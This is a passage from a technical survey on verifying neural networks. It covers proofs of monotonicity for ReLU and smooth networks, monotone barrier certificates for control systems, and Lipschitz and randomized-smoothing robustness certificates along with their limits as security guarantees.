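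A representation counted as changed if its nearest neighbor among 1,300 images of the same class was a different image. This measure is sensitive because many of those images are alike. The network's predicted label changed for only about 3% of images after a one-pixel move and 12% after a nine-pixel move. By the same sensitive measure, a one-pixel move changed the representation of about 40% of images in DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, two large models trained on very large image datasets, though DINOv2's label changed for under 7%. Even so, that training had not produced the property.

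Shifman and Weiss's own method selects part of the image before it reaches the network, so no layer needs to have the property. A fixed rule scores every possible crop, and the network receives only the one with the highest score. After a small camera movement, the same crop usually still scores highest, so the network receives exactly the same pixels and must give the same answer. With DINOv2, a one-pixel movement could then change about 5% of representations, down from 38%, and accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.7%. The method fails when the selected crop leaves the picture or a higher-scoring one enters it. Both become more likely as the movement grows, and at nine pixels an adversary could again change nearly 40% of representations.

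## Proving monotonicity after training

A network can be monotone as a whole even if some of its layers are not and nothing restricts the signs of its weights. A verifier checks the trained network for monotonicity over a stated box of inputs. It treats the weights as fixed numbers, so the proof does not depend on how the network was trained.

### Two ways to pose the problem

One formulation searches for a counterexample directly. The verifier runs two copies of the network with the same weights, one on $x$ and one on $x'$, and solves

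$$\max_{x,\,x'}\; f(x)-f(x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_\alpha\le x'_\alpha,\quad x_{\neg\alpha}=x'_{\neg\alpha},$$

with both inputs in the box. The maximum is never below zero, because $x$ and $x'$ may be equal. If it is exactly zero, the network is monotone. If it is positive, it is the largest fall in the output, and the solution is a counterexample.

Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues (2020) point out in *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* that it is enough to search for pairs of inputs that differ in a single monotone feature. Raising the features one at a time leads from $x$ to $x'$ without leaving the box, so if the output is lower at $x'$, it must have fallen on at least one of these steps.

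The other formulation needs only one copy of the network. It finds the smallest slope in any monotone feature,

$$U=\min_{x,\;i\in\alpha}\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i},$$

and the network is monotone if $U\ge 0$. A negative $U$ gives the steepness of the worst decrease but not its size. A slope of $-1$ over a stretch of width 0.001 lowers the output by only 0.001.

### Solving the hiring score

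Both problems are hard to solve directly because ReLU has a kink. The standard remedy gives each ReLU a variable $z$ that is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. Let $s$ be the unit's weighted sum plus its bias, and let $l<0$ and $u>0$ be limits that $s$ cannot pass anywhere in the box. Then $y=\mathrm{ReLU}(s)$ exactly when some $z\in\{0,1\}$ satisfies

$$y\ge 0,\qquad y\ge s,\qquad y\le uz,\qquad y\le s-l(1-z).$$

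The second and fourth conditions force $y=s$ when $z=1$, and the first and third force $y=0$ when $z=0$. Every condition is linear, so the whole problem is a mixed-integer linear program, for which good commercial solvers exist. The slope formulation omits $y$ and only has to link $z$ to $s$, through $s\le uz$ and $s\ge l(1-z)$.

The hiring score $x_1-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1.8)$ has one ReLU that matters. On the unit square, $s=x_1+x_2-1.8$ lies between $l=-1.8$ and $u=0.2$, and the slope in experience is $1-2z$. The verifier splits on $z$:

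- If $z=0$, the slope is 1, so this case contains no violation.
- If $z=1$, the slope is $-1$. This case requires $x_1+x_2\ge1.8$, which the point $(1,1)$ satisfies, so $U=-1$ and the score is not monotone.

The pair formulation has two copies of the ReLU, so it splits into four cases, each a linear program. The largest fall in the output is 0.2, from $(0.8,1)$ to $(1,1)$.

On a smaller box where neither input exceeds 0.89, $s$ is at most $-0.02$. This rules out the case $z=1$, so the verifier has proved monotonicity on that box.

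The slope encoding can raise a false alarm when the box has limits of exactly 0.9. At the corner $(0.9,0.9)$, $s$ is zero, and the conditions allow $z$ to be either 0 or 1. The solver would set $z$ to 1 and report a slope of $-1$, although the score never falls inside this box. Alif and Afrin (2026), in *Monotonicity Under Federated Aggregation*, guard against such false alarms by moving each counterexample into the interior of its linear region and recomputing the slope there. That check would remove this one, because the region with slope $-1$ has no interior inside the box. The pair formulation doesn't raise the false alarm, because no pair of inputs in the box has outputs in the wrong order.

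With 100 ReLUs there are up to $2^{100}$ cases, about $10^{30}$, but solvers rarely have to check them all. They first let every $z$ take any value between 0 and 1, which gives an easy problem whose minimum is at or below the true one. If that minimum is non-negative, the proof is finished. For example, if the weight in the hiring score were $-0.5$ instead of $-2$, the slope would be $1-0.5z$, which is at least 0.5 for every allowed $z$. If the minimum is negative, the solver fixes one $z$ at 0 and then at 1, computes a new bound for each case, and drops any case whose bound is non-negative. This procedure is called branch and bound. A solver that runs out of time still has a valid lower bound on $U$, but if that bound is negative, the answer is "unknown".

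### One applicant or every applicant

Liu and colleagues distinguish between checking monotonicity for one individual and checking it over the whole domain. The individual check takes a real record $x$ and searches for an input that scores higher than $x$, despite being no higher in any monotone feature and equal in all the others. Because $f(x)$ is a known number, this check needs only one copy of the network.

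In the hiring example, the applicant at $(1,1)$ fails this check because they score 0.6, while the applicant at $(0.8,1)$ scores 0.8 with less experience. The applicant at $(0.8,1)$ passes because nobody with less experience and the same salary scores higher, even though these two applicants form the counterexample. The individual check tests only whether someone with less experience is treated better, so the person who benefits from the violation passes.

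Checking monotonicity for even one record requires a solver, because plots that vary one feature at a time can miss violations. Liu and colleagues' COMPAS network predicts a person's risk of reoffending, which should never fall as any of four counts rises: adult convictions, juvenile felonies, juvenile misdemeanors and other convictions. The plots for one person looked monotone, but the solver found a counterpart with no higher count in any of the four and a higher predicted risk.

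A small invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose two monotone features can each be low or high, and the network gives these risks:

| | Second feature low | Second feature high |
|---|---|---|
| First feature low | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| First feature high | 0.5 | 0.6 |

For the person who is high in both features, lowering either one reduces the risk from 0.6 to 0.5, as it should, but lowering both raises it to 0.7. The single-feature violations are in the top row and the left column, which plots through the bottom-right cell don't cover.

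Liu and colleagues compute $U$ for the whole domain. This is straightforward with one hidden layer, because the slope is a weighted sum of the $z$ variables. With more layers, the slope contains products of these variables, because a change in an input affects the output through a given path only if every ReLU on that path is on. Giving each path its own variable quickly becomes impractical, since a network with three hidden layers of 20 units has 8,000 paths from each input.

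They therefore cut a deep network into pairs of layers and verify each pair separately. If every pair is monotone, so is the network, but a monotone network can contain pairs that are not. For example, two successive pairs that each compute $-x$ together give $x$, which is monotone, although both pairs fail verification. To avoid such cases, they apply the penalty to every pair during training, so that the network learns to be monotone pair by pair, which the verifier can check.

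Training and verification then alternate. The penalty's weight starts at 1 and increases tenfold each time the network fails verification. Repeated attempts don't weaken the result, because a proof covers the whole box.

In one network that passed verification, 42,972 of 100,000 paths from monotone inputs to the output had a negative product of weights. The non-negative-weight construction could not have produced that network, so verification allows a wider class of models. The gain in accuracy was modest. On COMPAS, the verified networks reached 68.8%, about a point above deep lattice networks but slightly below the newer constructions. On a chest X-ray dataset, they reached 66.3%, compared with 65.4% for the best competitor, but only because Liu and colleagues also trained the part of the network that processes the image. When they kept that part fixed, as they did for the lattice networks,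 accuracy was 62.3%, below all five alternatives.

Checking a pair of layers with 100 units in the first took less than four seconds on a machine with 48 cores.

### Counterexamples as training data and as corrections

Sivaraman and colleagues use the pair formulation and an SMT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions has a solution. Their tool, COMET, uses the counterexamples in two ways.

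COMET can retrain the network on counterexamples to monotonicity. For each training record, the solver varies only the monotone features. It finds the input below the record with the highest prediction and the input above it with the lowest, if these violate monotonicity. In regression tasks, COMET labels the record and its counterexamples with the average of the network's predictions for them. In classification tasks, the counterexamples take the record's label. The network then trains on the enlarged dataset, and the cycle repeats.

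Searching around training records is faster than searching the whole box, and it avoids strange inputs that would make poor training examples. But it limits what retraining can fix, because the free features only take combinations found in the data. The number of test records with counterexamples fell by 62% on average, but some remained in most cases.

The other use gives an actual guarantee. Instead of repairing the network, COMET corrects each prediction when someone asks for it. The upper envelope of $f$ is

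$$f^{u}(x)=\max\{f(x') : x'_\alpha\le x_\alpha,\; x'_{\neg\alpha}=x_{\neg\alpha}\},$$

the highest score of anyone who is no higher in the monotone features and equal in the rest. The envelope is monotone whatever $f$ is. Raising a monotone feature only enlarges the set of inputs in the maximum, and the maximum over a larger set cannot be lower. The lower envelope takes the minimum over inputs above $x$ and is monotone for the same reason.

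At the top salary, the upper envelope of the hiring score rises to 0.8 and stays there, so the most experienced applicant gets 0.8 instead of 0.6. The lower envelope rises to 0.6 and stays there, which lowers the score of the applicant at $(0.8,1)$ from 0.8 to 0.6. Both envelopes are monotone, but neither gives the most experienced applicant the correct score of 1. COMET uses whichever envelope fits the training data better.

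When several features are monotone, the search has to vary them together. In the risk table above, an envelope that lowered one feature at a time would not be monotone, because it would give 0.7 to someone with only one high feature and 0.6 to someone with two. The joint search gives everyone 0.7.

Sivaraman and colleagues first measured how often ordinary networks violate monotonicity. On Auto MPG, where predicted fuel economy should fall with weight, engine displacement and horsepower, up to 50% of records had a counterexample. The highest rate across their four datasets was 98%. The next table lists mean squared errors on test data for their two regression datasets. In the Boston rows, the networks predict house prices, which should rise with the number of rooms and fall with the crime rate.

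| Monotone features | Original network | Envelope only | Retraining only | Both | Deep lattice network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto MPG, all three | 9.33 | 9.63 | 8.63 | 8.81 | 13.34 |
| Boston, rooms | 14.37 | 14.19 | 12.24 | 11.54 | 15.93 |
| Boston, crime | 14.37 | 14.02 | 11.66 | 11.07 | 12.06 |
| Guaranteed monotone | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The envelope barely reduced accuracy. The benefit of retraining is less certain, because the errors came from three splits of small datasets and typically varied by 2 to 3 between splits. Accuracy hardly changed on the two classification datasets.

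Computing the envelope is also much faster than a full proof. On Auto MPG it added a few seconds to each prediction, whereas finding the worst pair for a single feature over the whole box took 48.29 minutes. The time per prediction grew with the size of the network. A few seconds might be fine for a mortgage decision, but not for a system that answers thousands of requests a second. The guarantee applies to the network and solver together, so if the solver times out and the program returns the raw prediction, that prediction has no guarantee.

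Alif and Afrin revived the retraining idea in 2026 with a search that needs less computation. Their program samples the box, keeps the points with the worst slopes, and makes small random moves from them to find even worse slopes. Retraining needs real violations but not the worst ones, so it can work without a solver.

### Smooth networks

The encoding above relies on ReLU being piecewise linear. Liu and colleagues describe an extension to smooth activations that uses piecewise approximations as bounds. *A Mathematical Certification for Positivity Conditions in Neural Networks* (Polo-Molina, Alfaya and Portela, 2024) presents LipVor, which evaluates the slope at finitely many points and uses a Lipschitz constant to bound how much it can change between them.

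Suppose the slope in a monotone feature is $v>0$ at some point and $L$ is a Lipschitz constant for the slope. The slope then stays positive inside a ball of radius $v/L$ around that point. If such balls cover the box, the network is monotone in that feature on the box. For example, suppose a network has a single input $x$ between 0 and 1, with slope 0.5 at both $x=0.25$ and $x=0.75$, and $L=1.9$. Each ball has a radius of about 0.26. Every input is within 0.25 of one of the two points, so these two slope evaluations are enough to prove monotonicity on the whole interval.

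In several dimensions it is harder to tell whether the balls leave a gap. LipVor divides the box into Voronoi cells, each containing the inputs that are closer to one evaluated point than to any other. A ball covers its cell if it reaches the cell's farthest corner. If any ball doesn't cover its cell, LipVor evaluates the slope at one of the uncovered corners, redraws the cells and checks again. It stops when every ball covers its cell or when it finds a slope below a chosen margin $\varepsilon$.

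The margin is necessary because a zero slope at one point can't be used to certify the points around it. A monotone network that levels off somewhere therefore fails the check, and with $\varepsilon=0.1$ a slope of 0.05 counts as a counterexample even though it has the right sign. The method also doesn't work for ReLU networks, because their slopes jump at the kinks and so have no Lipschitz constant.

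Polo-Molina and colleagues prove that LipVor finishes after at most

$$N\le\frac{\mathrm{Vol}(\bar\Omega)}{\mathrm{Vol}\left(B(\varepsilon/2L)\right)}$$

evaluations, where $B(r)$ is a ball of radius $r$ and $\bar\Omega$ is the box extended by $\varepsilon/2L$ on every side. They tested two very small networks. One had ten hidden units and predicted the temperature of a rod, given position and time, from 30 noisy simulated measurements. Both ends of the rod warmed steadily, so the temperature should never fall with time. The penalized network failed. LipVor found the first counterexample after 22 steps and after 700 steps had certified 66.2% of the box. After further training with a penalty at the counterexamples, the network passed in 581 steps, with a slightly higher test $R^2$ (0.995 instead of 0.994).

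The other network scored job candidates from four psychologists' ratings and had two hidden layers of five units. LipVor certified it in 423 steps, far fewer than the formula's limit of about 33,000 for this network, with $L=0.91$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$. But with the 13 inputs of COMPAS and the same two constants, the limit would be about $9\times10^{16}$ steps. The experiments give no evidence that the method would remain practical with that many inputs.

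### Using a general-purpose verifier

Most verifiers check properties of one run of a network, such as whether the output stays above zero for every input in a box. Monotonicity involves comparing two runs, and computer scientists call such a requirement a hyperproperty. Boetius and Leue show how to convert a hyperproperty into a property of a single, larger network.

The larger network has three parts. A small input network generates the inputs to compare, copies of the original network process them, and a small output network computes a number that is non-negative exactly when the outputs satisfy the requirement. All the parts use standard operations. For example, a maximum can be written as $\max(a,b)=\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)+b$. The same method can express global robustness, a Lipschitz bound, or the rule that changing a protected attribute must not change a decision.

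Their printed version for monotonicity lets the other features differ, but this is easy to correct. For the hiring score, give the larger network three inputs, $a$, $b$ and $x_2$, and let it compute

$$f(\max(a,b),\,x_2)-f(\min(a,b),\,x_2).$$

The score is monotone in experience if this number is never negative. At $a=0.8$, $b=1$ and $x_2=1$ it is $0.6-0.8=-0.2$.

This formulation leaves no margin for approximate bounds, because the smallest possible difference is zero for every monotone network, at $a=b$. Suppose $f(x)=x$ on the interval from 0 to 1. A verifier that bounds the two copies separately finds that each output is between 0 and 1, so its lower bound on the difference is $-1$. Splitting the interval into pieces of width 0.01 improves this to $-0.01$ for two inputs in the same piece, but even finer splitting never brings it to zero. The verifier has to track what the copies share,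 accept a small tolerance, or work with slopes, which can be safely above zero. Researchers are actively working on specialized methods for comparing runs. For example, *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) develops one for global robustness over a box.

### Worst-case difficulty and the networks handled so far

Deciding whether a ReLU network is monotone on a box is co-NP-complete, which Wurm credits to earlier work and proves again with an explicit construction. The hard part is proving that no violation exists, since violations are easy to confirm. Given the on/off pattern of every ReLU in two copies of the network, one for each input, a linear program quickly finds a pair of inputs that violates monotonicity.

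Wurm's construction starts with a logical formula and builds a ReLU network $g$ whose output is zero everywhere if no assignment of true and false satisfies the formula, and reaches 1 otherwise. A further input $t$, between 0 and 1, gives the network

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(g(z)-t).$$

If $g$ is zero everywhere, the output is zero for every $t$ and the network is monotone. If $g(z)$ is positive for some $z$, the output falls as $t$ rises. A fast method for checking monotonicity could therefore also quickly decide whether formulas have solutions, which no method can do in polynomial time on every formula unless P equals NP.

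Robustness verification is in the same complexity class, so verifying monotonicity is no harder in this sense, and the same solvers can handle both. For networks with sigmoid-like activations, Wurm shows that the problem is at least as hard as deciding whether a statement about polynomials holds for all real numbers. LipVor doesn't contradict this, because it uses a margin $\varepsilon$ to replace the exact question with an easier one.

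Worst-case results are weak evidence about a particular trained network. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) notes that verification is NP-hard in general but that verifiers have improved rapidly. It names α,β-CROWN, which combines branch and bound with quickly computed bounds on every unit, as the state of the art. Results for monotonicity over a whole box are much less impressive, as the next table shows.

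| Source | Network | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Pair of layers, 100 ReLUs in the first | Smallest slope in the box | Under 4 seconds |
| Sivaraman and colleagues | ReLU network for Auto MPG | Worst pair in one feature | 48.29 minutes |
| Polo-Molina and colleagues | Two hidden layers of 5 smooth units | Positive slopes in the box | Proved in 423 steps |
| Alif and Afrin | Two hidden layers of 32 or 64 ReLUs | Sign of the slopes in the box | No rule proved in 30 seconds each |

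Alif and Afrin wrote an exact encoding for networks of any depth that does not split them into pairs of layers. It uses extra linear constraints to handle the products in the slope. In preliminary runs, it did not finish within 90 seconds per rule, even with 80 binary variables. They then searched for counterexamples and followed this with branch and bound on the input box, applying both steps to 51 combinations of rule and trained model for each training method.

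The program proved none of the rules for any network without built-in monotonicity. For networks trained with a penalty at counterexamples, it found violations of 63% of the rules and could neither prove nor disprove the rest. On average, it proved monotonicity on 25% of the box for these networks and 15% for networks trained without a penalty. Random sampling had already shown, with 95% confidence for each model, that the counterexample-trained networks violated their rules on less than 0.2% of the box. But the violations were real, with slopes between $-0.10$ and $-0.19$ (in log-odds per standard deviation of the feature).

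Several differences may explain the contrast with Liu and colleagues' four seconds. Liu and colleagues were solving a one-layer problem without products, and they had trained their networks to pass that particular check. Alif and Afrin didn't train for verifiability, and they say that longer time limits or tighter bounds might well certify some of their penalized networks. Their results are therefore weak evidence about what the best current verifiers could do, but they show that a penalty alone doesn't make a network easy to verify.

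Industrial users can avoid the difficulty by proving a narrower property. *veriFIRE* (2026) describes a wildfire detector that should respond at least as strongly when a fire in the image becomes more intense. Each query uses one background image and one fire, and adds a layer that turns the fire's intensity, a single number, into the combined image. The verifier then has only one input, however many pixels the image has. Each proof covers a line through the space of images, so a different background or fire needs a new query.

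### Monotone certificates for control systems

If the developer can choose the network to be verified, monotonicity can make it easier to prove another property. The barrier certificates of Alavi and colleagues, which prove that a system never reaches an unsafe state, are one example. *Monotone Neural Barrier Certificates* (Jafarpour, Nadali and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, sets out the conditions to check.

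As in the later work, both the certificate $N$ and the system's next state $F(x,d)$, which depends on the state $x$ and the disturbance $d$, must be monotone. The verifier divides the states into boxes, each with a lowest corner $\underline{x}$ and a highest corner $\overline{x}$, and checks three conditions for thresholds $\gamma\le\delta\le\eta$:

1. $N(\overline{x})\le\gamma$ for every box that contains starting states.
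2. $N(\underline{x})>\eta$ for every box that contains unsafe states.
3. For every box with $N(\underline{x})\le\delta$, $N(F(\overline{x},d))\le\delta$ for the largest disturbances $d$.

Because of monotonicity, a check at the corners of a box holds for the whole box. Jafarpour and colleagues describe this as reducing verification to the boundaries of the starting and unsafe sets. That is accurate for the first two conditions, which only need to be checked at the highest starting states and the lowest unsafe states, but the third condition applies to every box in the state space.

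Any division into boxes is allowed, which according to the 2025 paper avoids the cost of a fine grid, but coarse boxes can make a safe system fail the check. Take a system that halves its state at each step, with states from 0 to 1, $N(x)=x$ and $\delta=0.4$. With a single box, the condition applies because the lowest corner has $N(0)=0$, and the check fails because the highest corner moves to 0.5, which is above 0.4. With two boxes that meet at 0.5, the lower box passes because 0.5 moves to 0.25, and the condition doesn't apply to the upper box because its lowest corner is already above 0.4. Ten intervals in each of six dimensions would make a million boxes. The paper contains proofs but no experiments, so it doesn't show how many boxes real systems need.

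*Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (2026) learns local certificates for the parts of a larger system and adds a global condition that links them.

### Inputs outside the box and models that change

A proof applies only to the box and weights given to the verifier. Alif and Afrin set their box's limits to the smallest and largest values in the training data, so a later applicant with a higher income than anyone in those data would be outside it. For the hiring score, the proof for inputs up to 0.89 doesn't cover an applicant at 0.95. The developer can try to prove the property on a wider box, but it may be false there, as it is on the full unit square. Alternatively, the developer can move values outside the box to its nearest edge before they reach the network, as with lattices.

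Even a small change to the weights invalidates the proof. If retraining moved the bias in the hiring score from $-1.8$ to $-1.7$, the score would again decrease with experience inside the box with limits of 0.89. At $x_2=0.89$, it would drop from 0.81 to 0.73 as experience rose from 0.81 to 0.89. Proving the property for a whole range of weights at once could cover such changes, but Wurm shows that uncertain weights make verification much harder in general. Even for networks with no activation functions, where the usual verification problems are easy, verification becomes as hard as solving systems of polynomial equations and inequalities over the real numbers.

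Combining two verified models doesn't preserve the property either. In federated learning, several organizations train copies of a model on their own data, and a server averages the weights. Alif and Afrin give an example with one ReLU in each network. Both $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x)$ and $-3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2-x)$ are monotone, but averaging their weights and biases gives

$$-\mathrm{ReLU}(0.5x+1),$$

which falls everywhere above $x=-2$. The server would have to verify the averaged model after every round. Networks with non-negative weights don't have this problem, because the average of non-negative weights is also non-negative.

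## Robustness certificates for individual inputs

A network can be monotone over a whole box, but it can't usefully be robust over a whole box in the same simple sense. Suppose a classifier had to give the same label to any two images within a distance $\varepsilon$ of each other. Short steps lead from any image in the box to any other, and the label could not change on any of them, so every image would get the same label. Boetius and Leue point this out when they formalize robustness as a global property. Researchers therefore usually certify robustness around one input at a time. A classifier $F$ is robust at $x$ with radius $\varepsilon$ if

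$$F(x')=F(x)\quad\text{whenever}\quad \|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon.$$

The inputs $x'$ within that distance form a ball around $x$. The certificates below most often use Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

### A certificate from the gap between two scores

A classifier computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. One way to get a certificate is to limit how fast the scores can change. Suppose an image scores 3.0 for "cat" and 1.8 for "dog", and each score has a Lipschitz constant of 2, so it changes by at most 2 per unit of distance. Within a distance $\varepsilon$, the cat score can fall by at most $2\varepsilon$ and the dog score can rise by at most $2\varepsilon$. The gap of 1.2 therefore shrinks by at most $4\varepsilon$, and "cat" stays ahead at every distance below 0.3.

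In general, if class $j$ has the highest score $s_j$ and $K_i$ is the Lipschitz constant of score $s_i$, the label cannot change within any distance below

$$\min_{i\ne j}\frac{s_j-s_i}{K_i+K_j}.$$

If the constants differ, a class other than the one with the second-highest score may set the limit. A third class, "fox", with a score of 1.5 and a constant of 4 would reduce the radius to $1.5/6=0.25$. The formula is also conservative, because it assumes that one score falls as fast as it can while the other rises as fast as it can. Bounding the difference between the two scores directly often gives a larger radius.

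The method certifies a useful radius only if the bound on the network's Lipschitz constant is small. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) reports an upper bound of more than ten million for an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With a bound that large, even a gap of 10 between the scores would certify a radius of at most about a millionth. The paper's training method, which penalizes a network whenever its bound is too large to certify a training image, reduced the bound to 15.8.

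Certified accuracy at radius $\varepsilon$ is the share of test inputs that the network labels correctly and that are certified at that radius. The table shows results from Leino and colleagues on CIFAR-10 for a radius of 36/255, with color values scaled to the range 0 to 1. The attack is a standard gradient-based search for a change within the radius that alters the label.

| Method | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy | Time to certify the test set |
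|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.7% | 31.9% | 0.0% | – |
| One Lipschitz bound for all inputs | 77.0% | 69.2% | 58.4% | 0.4 seconds |
| A new Lipschitz bound for each input | 65.7% | 60.8% | 51.3% | 5.8 seconds |
| Randomized smoothing | 74.1% | – | 64.2% | 10.2 hours |

Randomized smoothing classifies many copies of an image, each with random noise added, and returns the most frequent label. Its certificates have a small chance of being false, whereas the Lipschitz certificates are proofs.

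The second row divides the test images into four groups. The network labeled 58.4% correctly with a certificate and mislabeled 23.0%. The attack changed the network's label for another 7.8%. The attack failed on the remaining 10.8%, but these images have no certificate, so we don't know whether the network is robust on them. These figures are from 2021, and later Lipschitz networks such as LipNeXt have done better, but the same groups appear in any such test.

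### Certificates in advance and at run time

Suppose a developer draws 100 test images at random and certifies 70. The proofs cover only the 70 balls around those images. From the success rate, the developer can also estimate with 95% confidence that between about 60% and 79% of all images from the same source could be certified in the same way. A new image from that source has no certificate until someone computes one, and with radii as small as those above, it is unlikely to fall inside one of the 70 balls.

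A larger test narrows the interval. For the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10, a certified accuracy of 58.4% has a margin of error of about one percentage point. But neither interval applies to images from a different source. If a new camera produced duller images and the typical gap between the scores fell from 1.2 to 0.8, the radius in the cat example would fall from 0.3 to 0.2, too small for a certificate at $\varepsilon=0.25$. The certified share could drop to zero, and testing more images from the old camera would not reveal this. A developer has to measure the certified accuracy under a particular shift on labeled inputs from the new source.

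A program can compute a robustness certificate for each new input as it arrives. A Lipschitz bound on the whole network covers every input, so the certificate holds wherever the input came from. A shift in the input distribution may change how many inputs get certificates, but it can't make a certificate false.

The amount of computation needed to certify an input depends on the bound. A local Lipschitz constant, which limits steepness only near one input, is usually smaller than the global one but has to be recomputed for each input. Leino and colleagues compute the global constant once, after training, so certifying a new image takes hardly longer than classifying it. They also prove that a global constant need not certify fewer inputs. If local constants certify a finite set of inputs for one classifier, some other classifier gives those inputs the same labels and certifies all of them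 with its global constant. The theorem does not show that training will produce that classifier.

The global constant must be a true upper bound, because an estimate that is too low could produce false certificates. Leino and colleagues estimate each layer's contribution with an iterative calculation, which they cut short during training to save time. The calculation has to run until it converges before anyone relies on the certificates. Rounding errors can also produce false certificates.

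### Certified inputs with the wrong label

The definition of robustness compares $F(x')$ with $F(x)$ and doesn't involve the correct label. If the image that scored 3.0 for "cat" and 1.8 for "dog" actually shows a dog, its certificate is still valid, but the network gives the wrong label throughout the ball.

Certified accuracy excludes such cases only because testers know the correct labels, which aren't available at run time. For the CIFAR-10 network with a certified accuracy of 58.4%, as many as 23.0% of the test images could be certified with a wrong label, so as few as 72% of the certified images could be labeled correctly. The actual share is probably higher, since wrong answers tend to have smaller gaps, but certified accuracy alone doesn't establish that.

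Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give an extreme example, a randomized classifier that returns the same class with probability 0.75 for every input. For a smoothed classifier, the certified radius is

$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities of the two most frequent labels, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. (In practice, a program uses cautious estimates of the two probabilities.) With $p_1=0.75$ and $p_2=0.25$, the radius is $0.67\sigma$ for every possible input, although the classifier ignores its input entirely. Its certified accuracy would expose the problem. With ten equally common classes, it would be 10%.

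An attacker can also produce certified errors deliberately. In *Breaking Certified Defenses* (2020), Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein moved images far outside their certified balls with changes that people would hardly notice. Classifiers then gave the altered images wrong labels with strong certificates. The original image's certificate still holds, because it covers only the ball around that image. The altered image is the center of a different ball, where the classifier consistently gives the wrong label.

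Such changes are possible because Euclidean distance is a poor measure of what people notice. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, the CIFAR-10 radius in the table is 36. This allows one color value to change by 36 levels, or 1,296 values to change by one level each, since $\sqrt{1296}=36$. But brightening all 3,072 color values in a CIFAR-10 image by one level, the smallest change an ordinary image file can store, moves the image by $\sqrt{3072}\approx55$, which is outside the certified radius. Brightening them by ten levels, about 4% of the scale, moves the image more than 15 times the certified radius.

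Cullen and colleagues state the general rule that, when an attacker can change all $d$ numbers in an input, a Euclidean certificate of radius $r$ guarantees protection only if each change is at most $r/\sqrt d$. This limit is 0.65 levels in the CIFAR-10 example. They add that such certificates are also unlikely to cover rotations and shifts of an image.

### Whether certificates provide security

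Cullen and colleagues argue from such cases that certified robustness does not yet amount to security. A certificate doesn't show that an image is unaltered, because altered images can have certificates too. Altered images may tend to have smaller certified radii, since they often lie near a boundary between classes, but no theorem justifies using the radius to detect them. Cullen and colleagues conclude that a certificate scheme currently gives users reliable information only when it doesn't issue a certificate.

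Suppose an image has a certificate of radius 0.3, and an attacker could have moved it by at most 0.3. The original image must then lie inside the certified ball and would have received the same label, so even if there was an attack, it did not change the decision. Cullen and colleagues accept that the label stays constant under such a limit, and rightly add that it may still be wrong. The weak point is the limit, which is an assumption about the attacker, and the network doesn't guarantee it.

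Their other objections concern deployment. A radius is hard to interpret without knowing the data, because a ball of radius 2 might contain every image in one dataset and only its own center in another. Certificates can also help an attacker, because a certified ball is a region the attacker needn't search, so Cullen and colleagues recommend showing them only to trusted users. And the usual certificates cover only changes to an input at run time, not tampering with the training data or theft of the model.

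Cullen and colleagues respond to two objections. The first is that partial protection is better than none. They agree, but expect the word "guarantee" to make users complacent and turn certificates into "security theater". The second is that certificates are still basic research aimed at specialists, who understand the limits. Cullen and colleagues respond that less technical people will eventually rely on the same claims and may misread them. Both responses are predictions about how people will behave, supported by analogy with privacy guarantees. They call for research on how the presentation of certificates affects users' expectations.

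### Networks that abstain

The argument that global robustness forces a constant classifier assumes that the classifier must always give a label. Leino and colleagues drop that assumption. They add an extra output, written $\bot$, for inputs that the network can't certify. With $j$ again the class with the highest score, the score of the extra output is

$$s_\bot=\max_{i\ne j}\left(s_i+(K_i+K_j)\varepsilon\right),$$

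and the network abstains if $s_\bot$ is at least as high as $s_j$. For the image with scores of 3.0 and 1.8 and constants of 2, a radius of 0.25 gives $s_\bot=1.8+4\times0.25=2.8$, so the network answers "cat". A radius of 0.35 gives 3.2, and the network abstains.

Suppose a network returns the original classifier's label for an input only after verifying that the label is the same everywhere within $\varepsilon/2$ of that input, and abstains otherwise. Then any two inputs within $\varepsilon$ of each other receive the same label unless the network abstains on at least one of them. This holds for every such pair because the midpoint is within $\varepsilon/2$ of both inputs, so if the network labels both, the original classifier must give the midpoint the same label as each of them.

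During training, $\bot$ counts as a wrong answer for every example. The network can avoid outputting $\bot$ only by widening the gap between scores or reducing its Lipschitz constants, so ordinary training also encourages robustness.

A network that always abstained would satisfy the guarantee, so the guarantee means little without the abstention rate. The CIFAR-10 figures imply a rate between 18.6%, if every wrongly labeled image has a certificate, and 41.6%, if none has. The rate could be quite different on shifted inputs.

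Leino and colleagues would ideally like the network to abstain only on inputs unlike real data. The method doesn't ensure this, because it tests an input's distance from a boundary between classes, not from the training data. For example, a classifier could have one input $x$ and two scores, $x$ and $-x$, and be trained on values between $-1$ and 1. Its certified radius is 0.1 at $x=0.1$, well within the training range, and 100 at $x=100$, far outside it. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, the network would abstain at $x=0.1$ and answer at $x=100$, so abstention can't replace a check for unfamiliar inputs.

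### Changes produced by a generative model

If a ball around an input doesn't match realistic changes, a developer can try to certify a set that matches them better. *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (Wu, Tagomori and colleagues, 2022) does this with a generative model $G$, a network trained to produce altered versions of an image. $G$ takes an image $x$ and a short list of numbers $z$ that controls the alteration. The verifier joins $G$ to the classifier and checks whether the classifier labels $G(x,z)$ correctly for every $z$ in a chosen ball. A small ball of $z$ values can correspond to large changes in pixels. Because the property requires the correct label and not just a constant one, a proof also rules out the possibility that the classifier gives all these images the same wrong label.

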